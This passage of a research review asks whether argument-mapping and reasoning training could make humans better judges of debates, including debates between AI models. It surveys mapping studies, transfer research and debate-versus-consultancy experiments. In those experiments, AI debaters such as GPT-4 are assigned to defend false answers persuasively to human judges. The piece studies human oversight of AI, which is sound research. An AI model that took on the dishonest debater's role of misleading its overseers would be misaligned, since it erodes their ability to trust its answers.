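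They corrected for these differences in several ways. For example, they paired each control student with the most similar seminar student and compared the pairs. They also sorted all the students into four bands by estimated chance of taking the seminar and compared students within each band. The estimated benefit ranged from 1.38 to 1.66 questions, close to the original 1.5. The result from one method was not statistically significant, but that method is known for noisy estimates.

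Corrections like these only account for measured differences. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull calculated that an unmeasured trait could explain the whole effect if it made one student in a matched pair 1.6 times as likely as the other to take the seminar, and if students with the trait would have improved more anyway. They don't regard 1.6 as a high threshold. For instance, students who felt they were bad at logic might have been especially keen to enrol, and might also have had the most to gain.

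This calculation doesn't show that any such trait exists. A large one is less likely because many of the control students Cullen and colleagues recruited had also been interested in the seminar. But the result is not strong enough for a reader to ignore the lack of randomisation.

Cullen and colleagues also ran a small study of essays. In one semester, 15 seminar students had the same readings and essay topics as a large introductory lecture class. A grader who didn't know the study's purpose or who had written each essay compared the seminar essays with a random sample of 44 from the lecture class. The seminar essays were better structured, presented the arguments more accurately and showed better understanding. The largest gap was in understanding, where the seminar essays averaged 7.5 out of 9 and the lecture essays 5.8. The overall effect size was 0.87, with a confidence interval from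 0.26 to 1.48.

A debate judge's task is more like understanding what an author has argued than answering multiple-choice questions, but the essay study is weaker. It has no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may already have been better writers. They had also studied these readings in a class of 15 with three instructors, which could have helped them understand the material even without drawing maps.

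### Why the choice of test matters

Before the Princeton study, most research on mapping used the CCTST. Cullen and colleagues chose the LSAT because they doubted that the CCTST measures reasoning well. They cite studies in which the same students took both tests. Neil Thomason and others described these studies in a 2013 report to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The gains on the CCTST matched earlier results, but the effect on the LSAT was only a third as large. If the usual Melbourne gain of 0.8 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.27, and students would have made some of that gain without the course.

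Cullen and colleagues say the exact reason for the discrepancy is unknown, but they suspect the poor quality of the CCTST. Its questions correlate only weakly with one another, and researchers have questioned whether it measures what it is supposed to. Its two versions also differ statistically, and some of their questions are identical or nearly so.

These faults could mislead a researcher, but they don't obviously explain gains that are three times too large:

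- Questions that correlate weakly make the scores noisier. Noise widens the spread of scores, which makes an effect size smaller.
- Shared questions could help students the second time they take the test. But they would help students in every course, and the comparison classes at Melbourne and Monash gained only about 1.3 questions.
- If one version is easier than the other, giving half the students each version first cancels out the difference on average. Twardy did this.

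The two tests may reward different things. In Twardy's example of the kind of question on the CCTST, two people eat out whenever a third is late for dinner, and the student has to say what must be true. Someone who has learned to slow down and check exactly what each sentence means could soon get more of these right. LSAT questions may depend more on general reading and reasoning ability, which takes longer to change. If so, the CCTST gains are real, but in a narrower skill than reasoning.

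Twardy argued, on the contrary, that students who improve on the CCTST must have learned something general, because mapping exercises look nothing like the test's questions. The LSAT results weaken this argument, because a general improvement should also show up on a good test of short arguments.

The Princeton results show that LSAT scores can improve substantially. The seminar students gained 0.63 standard deviations, before any comparison with the control group. Cullen and colleagues point to two unusual features of their course, its use of real academic texts and its detailed, prompt feedback.

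van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, is more sceptical about testing in general. Van der Brugge, who also worked on the Princeton study, argues that most critical thinking tests fail to meet the standards that psychologists set for measurement. Some tests do measure a skill reliably, but it is unclear how far that skill is anything more than intelligence or careful reading. This doubt applies to the LSAT as well.

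The thesis re-examines the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project, which ran in 2011 and 2012. The project tested whether mapping could improve critical thinking dramatically when teachers combined it with other proven techniques. The results were mixed, and problems with the methods made them hard to interpret. Van der Brugge still thinks the case for mapping is clearer than for any other way of teaching critical thinking. But the thesis recommends giving up on "critical thinking" as a target because the concept is too muddled. It recommends teaching people to read well and to understand the basic structure of arguments instead.

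Those two skills are roughly what a debate judge needs first, so it matters less than it might seem if a reasoning test partly measures careful reading. The LSAT is still the safer guide to how much a judge might gain, because its questions are about arguments and its scores are more reliable. Relying on it favours the lower estimates.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. This reduces the effect of luck in any single study, but it can't remove a weakness that most of the studies share.

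van Gelder's 2015 chapter pools 26 studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, many of them unpublished. The outcome in each is a critical thinking test that students took before and after the course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations. In the 15 courses that van Gelder classed as high-intensity, it was 0.85.

These averages measure how much students improved, not how much more they improved than students in a comparison group. Some of the 26 studies, including Harrell's, had comparison groups, but the chapter doesn't report how many, and the pooled figure doesn't use them. Van Gelder also noted that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a critical thinking course with mapping or a similar course without it.

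Van Gelder used averages from other meta-analyses in place of control groups. One found that students gain about 0.11 standard deviations from a semester at university. Subtracting this leaves a benefit from mapping of about 0.6, or 0.7 for high-intensity courses. Another meta-analysis, by Philip Abrami and colleagues, found an effect of 0.34 for college critical thinking courses of all kinds. Van Gelder concluded that mapping works considerably better than the usual alternatives.

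The comparison with 0.34 would be misleading if the mapping studies used weaker designs, which tend to give larger effects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a later meta-analysis by Abrami's team that compared results by study design. The average effect was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after a course, 0.33 in studies with a control group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. If weak designs exaggerated the mapping results in the same proportion, van Gelder's 0.7 would fall to about 0.54, almost exactly the difference between the mapping and comparison courses in the Melbourne data.

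So weak designs probably explain only part of mapping's apparent advantage over other courses. The choice of test could explain another part. According to Cullen and colleagues, most of the earlier mapping studies used the CCTST. If the CCTST exaggerates gains, a pooled average of those gains will be too high.

A newer meta-analysis, *The Effects of Argument Visualization Tools on Higher Education Learning Outcomes*, appeared in *Technology, Knowledge and Learning* in May 2026. It synthesized 14 studies and found significant improvements in critical thinking and academic writing, according to an announcement from Fairleigh Dickinson University, where one of its authors works (FDU, 2026). The benefits were largest for multilingual students and people learning English as a foreign language. They were also larger when teachers used the tools in focused, carefully supported lessons rather than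 throughout a whole course.

The announcement adds some support for the view that these tools help, but it doesn't give effect sizes or the number of studies with control groups, so it doesn't show whether the benefit is closer to 0.3 or 0.7. The result for language learners suggests that part of the benefit may come from making a difficult text easier to follow. If so, judges who read fluently would gain less.

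Researchers still publish studies that can't measure a benefit. *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* (2023) reports encouraging improvements among Italian university students after four days of mapping, but the study had no control group.

Whether these benefits count as large is partly a matter of judgement. *The Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Instruction in Critical Thinking* notes that even a trivial gain will be statistically significant in a big enough study, and suggests counting half a standard deviation as a medium effect. The benefit of mapping over other courses is at least that large on the CCTST and probably smaller than that on the LSAT.

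### Is it the diagram?

To find out whether diagrams matter, researchers would have to give two groups the same passages, the same hours of practice and the same amount of feedback. One group would draw maps and the other would analyse the arguments in writing. If the mappers improved more, the extra improvement would be due to the maps.

The large studies fall far short of this. The Princeton control students had no training in analysing arguments, and Cullen and colleagues say their design can't show how much of the improvement was due to visualization. One of the Monash courses spent only six weeks on critical thinking.

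The most useful comparison at Melbourne is the class in history and philosophy of science, because Neil Thomason, who devised the Rabbit Rule, taught it and strongly emphasized critical thinking but didn't use the software. The class gained 0.34 standard deviations, well below the mapping courses. But it had only 42 students, and the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.85, so the true effect could have been zero or nearly as large as that of mapping.

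*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) reports an eight-week trial in Galway, Ireland, that compared 81 psychology students in three groups: one learned argument mapping, one learned hierarchical outlining and one was a control group. Outlining also makes students decide which claims belong under which, but they use headings and subheadings in ordinary text instead of boxes and lines. Outlining should therefore help about as much as mapping if the benefit comes from organising an argument, and less if the diagram adds something more.

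The design is good, but the trial was too small to settle the question, whatever its result. Splitting 81 students three ways leaves about 27 per group, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups' final scores is about plus or minus half a standard deviation. Adjusting for earlier scores would narrow that margin somewhat. But the entire benefit of a mapping course is only about half a standard deviation, and the diagram can hardly account for more than that.

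When Irving and Askell suggested mapping as training for debate judges, they cited *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012). That study can't show whether the diagram is responsible either. Its 74 students took either an eight-week online course based on mapping or no course, so any benefit could have come from the course's other content.

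In 2018, Cullen and colleagues were running laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the diagram. One group of beginners learned to analyse arguments using diagrams, and another learned using prose. Both groups then read short arguments and answered questions about their structure. While answering, the first group could look at a diagram of each argument, and the second at a written description with the same content. The researchers predicted that the diagram group would score higher and improve more if diagrams help people analyse a text, and that the groups would do equally well if they don't.

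An experiment like this mainly tests whether a diagram helps people while they look at it. Training is supposed to make people better at reasoning when they have only the text. A diagram could easily do one without the other, just as a calculator helps people get sums right without making them better at arithmetic.

Van Gelder blames weaker results elsewhere on a lack of practice, and he could make the same objection to short trials. This would be a reasonable defence of the method's overall effect, since eight weeks of mapping might achieve little even if a more intensive semester would achieve a lot. But it wouldn't show that the diagram is responsible. If practice produces the gains, people who practised for just as long in prose might gain just as much, and no study has ruled that out.

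The evidence that practice matters is mixed. Donohue and colleagues divided 47 students from the 2002 Melbourne course by how long they had used the software. Those above the median gained 5.2 questions and those below it gained 2.4, which suggests that practice helps. But when they divided the same students into four groups, from least use to most, the average gains were 3.2, 1.6, 4.2 and 6.4. The students who used the software least, for about three hours in the whole semester, gained twice as much as the next group and more than twice as much as students in the comparison courses. Each group had only 10 to 13 students, so some of this is surely luck, and some students may have practised in ways that the software didn't record.

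Comparing whole courses doesn't show whether the diagram is responsible either. In van Gelder's meta-analysis, high-intensity courses produced larger gains, but these were courses where mapping was the main activity, students had a lot of homework and the instructors were very good at mapping. Any of these could explain the larger gains. The Princeton students practised far more than the Melbourne students, yet their advantage over their control group was no larger in standard deviations. However, their test also seems harder to improve on.

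Some research suggests that shorter critical thinking training can be worthwhile. Clearing House Unterricht reports that even intensive programmes lasting between an hour and two days had an effect, and that teaching worked best when students learned explicit principles and then applied them to concrete topics. The 2026 meta-analysis found more benefit from focused lessons than from using the tools throughout a course. These results don't show that a short course in mapping would match a semester of it, but they are a reason not to dismiss every short trial in advance.

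Van der Brugge's thesis gives some credit to both the diagram and the teaching. It concludes that mapping probably works as a "mediator in pedagogy", which presumably means that maps help because of what they let teachers and students do together. Tutors can find mistakes more quickly in a map than in an essay, and two students who have mapped the same passage can see exactly where they disagree.

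This explanation fits the results fairly well. Princeton students received detailed comments on their maps every week, and they improved substantially on a test where scores had barely risen in some earlier mapping courses. If this explanation is right, giving debate judges only mapping software and instructions would achieve much less than the Princeton seminar did, because the judges would also need someone to tell them when their maps were wrong. An outline or a numbered list of claims might then work as well as a map, if a teacher could see the same mistakes in it.

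## Do trained reasoning skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Training in reasoning can improve people's judgment on subjects the training didn't cover, and the improvement sometimes lasts for months. But the improvement is usually modest, and many people who have learned a rule don't use it without a reminder. None of the argument mapping courses tested whether students became better at judging debates, so the most useful evidence comes from other kinds of training.

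Psychologists call it "transfer" when practising one task improves performance on another. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry, which is near transfer because the two subjects are closely related. Studying algebra to get better at Chinese would require far transfer. Most cases are less clear, because a new task can resemble the practised one in some ways and differ from it in others.

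### How far is a debate from a mapping course?

Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that a century of debate about far transfer was inconclusive because researchers didn't specify what makes a task "far". They propose nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern the content of what people learn: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement researchers look for (such as speed or accuracy), and how much people have to remember without help. The other six concern the context: subject, physical setting, time since the training, purpose, social setting and format.

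The table applies the most relevant dimensions to two steps. The first is the Princeton students' step from mapping philosophy texts to answering LSAT questions. The second is the step from either of those tasks to judging a live debate.

| Dimension | From mapping philosophy to the LSAT | From either to judging a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Analysing one argument at a time | Analysing two opposing cases and weighing them |
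| Memory | Each question states what to look for, such as an assumption | Nobody tells the judge what to look for |
| Subject | From philosophy to short passages on many subjects | To any subject, including ones the judge knows nothing about |
| Time | The end of the same semester | Perhaps months or years later |
| Purpose | From coursework to a test | To deciding which answer is true |
| Social setting | From group work and homework to working alone | To questioning two debaters who both want to persuade the judge |
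| Format | From drawing maps to multiple choice | To reading a long exchange and stating a probability |

The first step, from the seminar to the LSAT, is fairly short because students still read written arguments in an academic setting and took the test soon after the course. Even so, the seminar's benefit on the LSAT was only about a third of a standard deviation. The second step, to judging debates, is longer on every dimension in the table, so expecting the same benefit there would be optimistic.

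In one respect, though, a debate is closer to a mapping course than the LSAT is. Debates contain objections and rebuttals, which students spend much of the course learning to map. A judge with enough time could map the debate, which is almost exactly what the course teaches. The judge would still have to decide how much weight each point deserves while two debaters argue for opposite answers.

### Exercising the mind in general

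Gobet and Sala present the most discouraging evidence. They describe an analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The training programmes included working memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise-based games. On average, they raised scores on distantly related tests by only 0.12 standard deviations.

Even that small benefit fell to an average of 0.00 when the analysis included only studies whose control groups did some other activity and corrected for unpublished results. Some studies had compared the trained group with people who did nothing, so the trained group might have improved just because its members expected to. Studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) had already found that the apparent benefits of chess, music and working memory training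 were smaller in better-designed studies.

Near transfer survived these checks. People who practise one memory task do get better at similar memory tasks.

Barnett and Ceci object to calculating a single effect size for far transfer, because it averages results from very different situations. Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test whether the situations differ. If some programmes worked and others didn't, the results would vary more than chance would explain, and Gobet and Sala found almost no such variation.

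Their reply is convincing for the programmes they studied, but none of those programmes taught people how to evaluate evidence. The results count against the idea that any demanding mental activity strengthens reasoning, an idea van Gelder also rejects. They are less relevant to a course that teaches people to find a missing premise and then tests them on arguments with missing premises.

They do show why control groups matter. The Princeton control students had no alternative training, so the seminar students' expectation of improving could have inflated the seminar's benefit. If expectation and selective publication together added 0.12 standard deviations there too, the adjusted benefit of 0.37 would fall to 0.25. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how large these biases are in research on argument mapping.

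### Teaching people a rule

Lessons in statistics have a better record. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that larger random samples tend to give better estimates of the population they come from. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey. One group read an explanation of the rule and watched a researcher draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn. Another read three everyday problems with worked solutions. A third group did both, which took about 25 minutes.

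Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one problem, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that the old man has seen far more results.

Without training, people used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers. The figure was 56% for those who had learned the rule, 54% for those who had read the examples, and 64% for those who had done both. The quality of the statistical answers also improved.

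The worked examples were all about things that people can measure objectively, such as sporting results. But the people who read them improved just as much on problems about personal impressions, such as choosing a college after a short visit. A debate judge needs this kind of transfer because debates can be about any subject.

However, the test was made easier by coming straight after the training and by instructions that mentioned the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. People who read only a one-sentence definition of the rule and a brief example scored 44%, about the same as people with no training, so a reminder alone didn't help. But the experiment didn't test how well the training would work without a reminder.

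Fong and colleagues tested this by telephoning 193 male students from a university statistics course for what they said was a survey about sports. They called a random half in the first week of the semester and the other half in the last week. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A statistical answer is that winners have often had an unusually good year and are likely to be closer to their normal level in the next one.

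The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. On a question about batting averages early in the season, it rose from 50% to 70%. On two other questions the course made no difference, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

This is impressive, because the students didn't know that the survey was connected with their course. But after a semester of statistics, 63% still missed the statistical explanation for the rookies' decline. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, make the same criticism of a later paper by Fong and Nisbett, in which training produced a statistically significant improvement but most students still didn't apply it to the problems.

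Longer training may improve reasoning more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning about everyday events, but a programme for debate judges could hardly last that long.

In *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) reviews research on schoolchildren and reports that practice in arguing with other people carries over to writing. Students who have practiced a lot include more opposing views in their essays and defend their own position better. Ricco's explanation is that they learn to raise the challenges themselves that an opponent would have raised. A judge with this habit might notice an objection that neither debater had mentioned.

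But Ricco also notes that students who justify claims well in their own essays can still struggle to find the main claim and the evidence in someone else's text, so making arguments and reading them are partly separate skills. This favours mapping courses over debating practice for training judges, because mapping students spend most of their time on other people's arguments.

### An hour of training for forecasters

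The Good Judgment Project, which inspired the idea of "superjudges", tested training over a much longer period. It ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each lasting up to nine months, and randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took at most an hour and taught trainees, for instance, to start with how often similar events had happened and to average independent estimates. They then estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date.

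The project scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Trained forecasters scored 10% to 12% better than untrained ones in the first two tournaments, and 6% to 7% better in the last two. These differences are roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' average scores. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the training also improved calibration, which matters for debate judges who have to state probabilities.

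The benefit also lasted through each tournament, with trained forecasters ahead at both the beginning and the end. It is hard to tell how long a single session would help after a tournament ended, because the project revised the training each year and kept returning forecasters in the same group.

An hour of forecasting training therefore seems to have improved forecasting about as much as a semester of argument mapping improved LSAT scores. The two tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the forecasters had a big advantage. Their lessons were about forecasting, they knew to apply them, and they could check their scores as events unfolded. The questions covered many subjects, but the task stayed the same. For the same reason, a short course written for debate judges might work better than a long course in mapping.

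The results don't show which part of the training worked. In the first year, the project also tried a course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases. It helped about as much as the course on probability, despite its quite different content. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question that year, which accounted for part of their advantage. Since the untrained group took no course, some of the benefit may have come from encouraging people to put in more effort.

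### Debiasing training and the racing decision

Debiasing training is meant to reduce a particular error, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Early attempts had little success. People often improved only on problems like those in the training, or only when they knew someone was testing them. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) reported better results from a single training session, with medium to large effects in two experiments that followed people over time.

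One of their methods was a detective game about a missing neighbour. Players make decisions that tend to bring out their biases, then receive an explanation, personal feedback and practice problems. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the game would improve a decision that students had no reason to connect with it.

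They offered the game to graduate business students in Paris, who chose when to play it. In an ordinary class, the students had to decide whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day, a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The potential winnings made racing look attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

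Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. (Some copies of the paper give 29%, which doesn't match these percentages.) They were also less confident in their decisions, which could help a debate judge, because the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

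Since students picked their own training dates, the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and several other differences, and the benefit remained. They also compared students who had played within three days before or after the case. These students should have been more alike. Among these 94 students, 48% of the trained group and 73% of the untrained group chose to race.

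The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. Among 57 students who had played the game between 43 and 52 days earlier, 63% wrongly chose to race. That rate is 9 percentage points lower than among untrained students, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small. Although the training helped, more than half of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

Training with diagrams has reduced reasoning errors in at least one study where the purpose of the training was unclear to participants. Truong (2022) studied the Linda problem, in which people often judge that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Training with Venn diagrams, which show one group inside another, reduced such errors. But few disputes in a debate are as simple as this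 specific error, which a simple picture can correct.

### Judging logic and judging truth

A debate judge has to decide which answer is true. Reasoning courses mostly teach people to decide whether an argument is good, and people may not use that skill when the question is about truth. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) reports two experiments with Australian students that give some reason to worry about this.

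The students read short arguments before and after a lesson in deductive logic. Here is one of them:

- If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little.
- John has eaten too little.
- Therefore, John is hungry.

The conclusion sounds plausible, but the argument is logically invalid because the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. For example, John might have eaten too little and have no appetite.

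With each argument, a cue on the screen showed students which of two questions to answer. If the cue was "Logic", they had to assume the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. If it was "Belief", they had to decide whether the conclusion fitted their general knowledge.

Before the lesson, students usually accepted invalid arguments like the one above. They usually rejected a second invalid kind, which has the same premises but concludes that John is full. Someone who understood the logic would reject both. The students seem to have used a shortcut, accepting a conclusion if it matched the wording of the premises.

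The lesson used diagrams to explain which forms of argument are valid, and students then took a practice test with feedback. In the second experiment, which had 130 students, anyone who scored below 90% on the test had to repeat the lesson, up to three times in total.

On logic questions, the lesson reduced the gap between students' acceptance rates for the first and second kinds of invalid argument from 93 percentage points to 21. On belief questions, the gap grew by an estimated 12 points, but the margin of error includes no change. The first experiment, with 202 students and a less effective lesson, had a similar result. The gap fell from 81 points to 50 on logic questions and from 46 to 37 on belief questions, but the drop on belief questions was small enough to be due to chance.

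Poor learning doesn't explain this. When Ghasemi and colleagues excluded the 32 students in the second experiment who never reached 90% on the practice test, the pattern was much the same. Students who could recognise an invalid argument when asked about logic still found its conclusion more believable if that conclusion matched the premises.

This matters because judges are asked "Which answer is true?", which sounds more like the belief question. A judge could finish a mapping course, be able to spot a gap in a debater's argument, and still choose the answer that sounds right. Some mapping lessons might even encourage the shortcut. The Rabbit Rule and the Holding Hands rule both require terms to match, and the argument about John's hunger satisfies both.

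However, the experiments don't show that judges will make this mistake. The belief instructions were to rely on general knowledge, so students who ignored the logic were doing what the researchers asked, whereas a debate judge is supposed to use the arguments. The lesson was also much shorter than a mapping course, and most debates depend on evidence that makes an answer more or less likely, rather than on strict logical proof.

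As a simple precaution, judges could write down, before giving a verdict, whether each debater's main reason supports that debater's answer and whether the opponent has refuted that reason. Those questions are closer to the logic task, on which the training did help.

### What helps a skill carry over

Teaching explicit rules helps reasoning skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, especially when the rules come with examples. In the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, people who were given both rules and examples did better than people who were given only one. Argument mapping courses provide both, because students spend weeks applying explicit rules to real arguments.

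Varied examples should also help. Fong and colleagues suspected they would have seen less transfer if their examples had come from a narrower field, and the detective game teaches people about confirmation bias through three kinds of puzzle. Melbourne students mapped press articles on many topics, while the Princeton passages all came from philosophy. Neither course seems to have given students much practice with the kind of text a debate judge reads, in which two people respond to each other and one defends a false answer.

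The forecasters and the players of the detective game received feedback on their own judgments. Mapping students also received feedback, more of it at Princeton than at Melbourne, but it was on the quality of maps and criticisms. Many of the arguments were about ethics or public policy, where nobody could tell students whether they had accepted a true conclusion. Judges could find out whether they were right by practising on debates with known answers.

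Mapping courses help least with remembering to use the skill. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, notes that students often fail to recognise that something they have learned applies in a new context. Twardy's students often broke the Rabbit Rule even during the mapping course, although they knew it, and after the course there is no tutor to point out the mistake.

Whoever runs the debates could remind judges to use the skill, for example by requiring a rough map before each verdict. This would probably make the training look more effective in an experiment, because the judges would use the skill. But they might well stop drawing maps once nobody required it.

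## How accurate are people at judging debates?

In the main experiments since 2023, people who judged a debate picked the right answer between 58% and 88% of the time. Accuracy was highest in debates about short stories, where debaters could prove what the text said, and lowest in debates about science and health, where judges could check less. Judges who are already right 88% of the time can't gain much from a course in argument mapping. Those at 58% could gain more, but only if poor reasoning causes their mistakes, and sometimes a judge has no way to tell which debater has the facts right.

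### Short debates that didn't help

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 and found no significant benefit from debate in either. They used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each judge had 90 seconds with the whole text and also read arguments for two competing answers. In one experiment the debaters made their case once, and in the other they could also rebut each other once.

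Michael and colleagues, who got better results a year later, suggest several reasons for the difference. Debaters who know the exchange will soon end have less to fear from lying, because nobody will make them defend the lie. The judges in the earlier experiment couldn't ask questions. They may also have learned more from 90 seconds of skimming than from the arguments, which would have given them little reason to pay attention to the debaters. The later experiment changed all of these things at once, so nobody knows which mattered.

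### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and let the judge decide when to stop. Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence by itself.

Of the 19 judges, 12 were undergraduate debaters with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All of them also debated, so they knew from experience how a person defends a false answer. People with this background probably judge better than the public does, and they would learn less from a course in argument analysis.

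The judges also got a lot of practice and feedback. As soon as a debate ended, the judge saw the correct answer and recorded on a form why the verdict was right or wrong and how sound the reasoning behind it had been. A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score. The group also met to go over debates that had gone wrong. These meetings became regular only after the participants had judged many debates between people, so most of the discussion was about consultancies and AI debaters. The resulting advice was mainly about questioning. For example, judges learned to ask a consultant for the text surrounding a quotation, and to describe how the opposite answer could be true and see whether the consultant could disprove it.

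Michael and colleagues don't report whether the judges improved with practice. They collected debates from February to August 2023 but only introduced consultancy in June, so the judges had probably had more practice, on average, when they judged consultancies. If practice helped, it should have raised the consultancy score more than the debate score, so it is unlikely to explain debate's advantage.

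Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on who was arguing. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, replaced the humans, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater that often repeated quotations. It was also less convincing than humans when defending the wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

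Judges had more trouble knowing how confident to be than picking the right answer. When they were at least 95% confident after a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, compared with −1 for a judge who simply stopped at 50% confidence. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the consultancy score. Even without it, consultancy judges would have scored no better on average than a judge who stopped at 50%, although they picked the right answer three times out of four, because they were too confident when they were wrong.

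The researchers then went through every debate that a judge got wrong and labelled the causes. Their percentages imply that there were 24 such debates, and one debate could have several causes:

| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) |
|---|---|
| The honest debater didn't use important evidence | 11 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 |
| The judge stopped after one round, or straight after changing sides | 8 |
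| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's | 7 |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 5 |
| The judge misread the question | 4 |
| The question itself was faulty | 3 |
| The judge fell for rhetoric or style | 2 |

Michael and colleagues think better judge training could raise accuracy further, though they point out that a simple rule requiring one more round would deal with the judges who stopped too early. The labels need some caution because the researchers knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, and an argument can look much clearer to someone who already knows it is correct.

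### AI debaters and selected judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced much better AI debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version it found most persuasive. The questions again came from QuALITY's science fiction stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round.

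The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company, then trained and tested them. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and gave the best explanations for their verdicts. They didn't select people for accuracy because in real use nobody would know the correct answers. The judges spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments before the main one, which had 47 questions and 953 verdicts.

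Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The same judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. This is surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

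Confidence was more informative here than in the earlier study. For finished transcripts, the judges were at least 75% confident about 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. If anything, they were underconfident, although the form capped confidence at 95%.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether judges learn. The judges got no feedback after their initial training, to limit learning during the study. Accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, but the questions and debaters changed each time, so judges could have improved without it showing in those figures.

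Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and blamed the honest debater's poor choice of quotations in 67% of these cases. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%.

Khan and colleagues also tried combining verdicts from up to six judges on the same question. They added up the confidence the judges placed on each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, which raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The combined verdicts could come from different debates, so some of this gain may come from a second honest debater finding a quotation that the first one missed. They leave open how much comes from the judges' mistakes cancelling out.

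*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk summarising this line of work, notes an important limit of the 2023 result: it comes from a single kind of task. The 2024 result has the same limit. People rarely have strong feelings about the plot of an obscure science fiction story, and few real disputes come with a text that settles them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong feelings. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the pandemic and half of whom were sceptical of those views.

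Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, debated whether a claim was true, citing sources the researchers had supplied. Judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds, and could ask questions in between. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
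| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most. Mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptical judges. However, debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

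People with opposite views of the pandemic gained equally, which is encouraging, but this was a milder test of prejudice than it sounds. The two groups started only about 2 points apart, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic barely predicted whether they would be right on a specific claim. A harder test would use claims that one group nearly always gets wrong.

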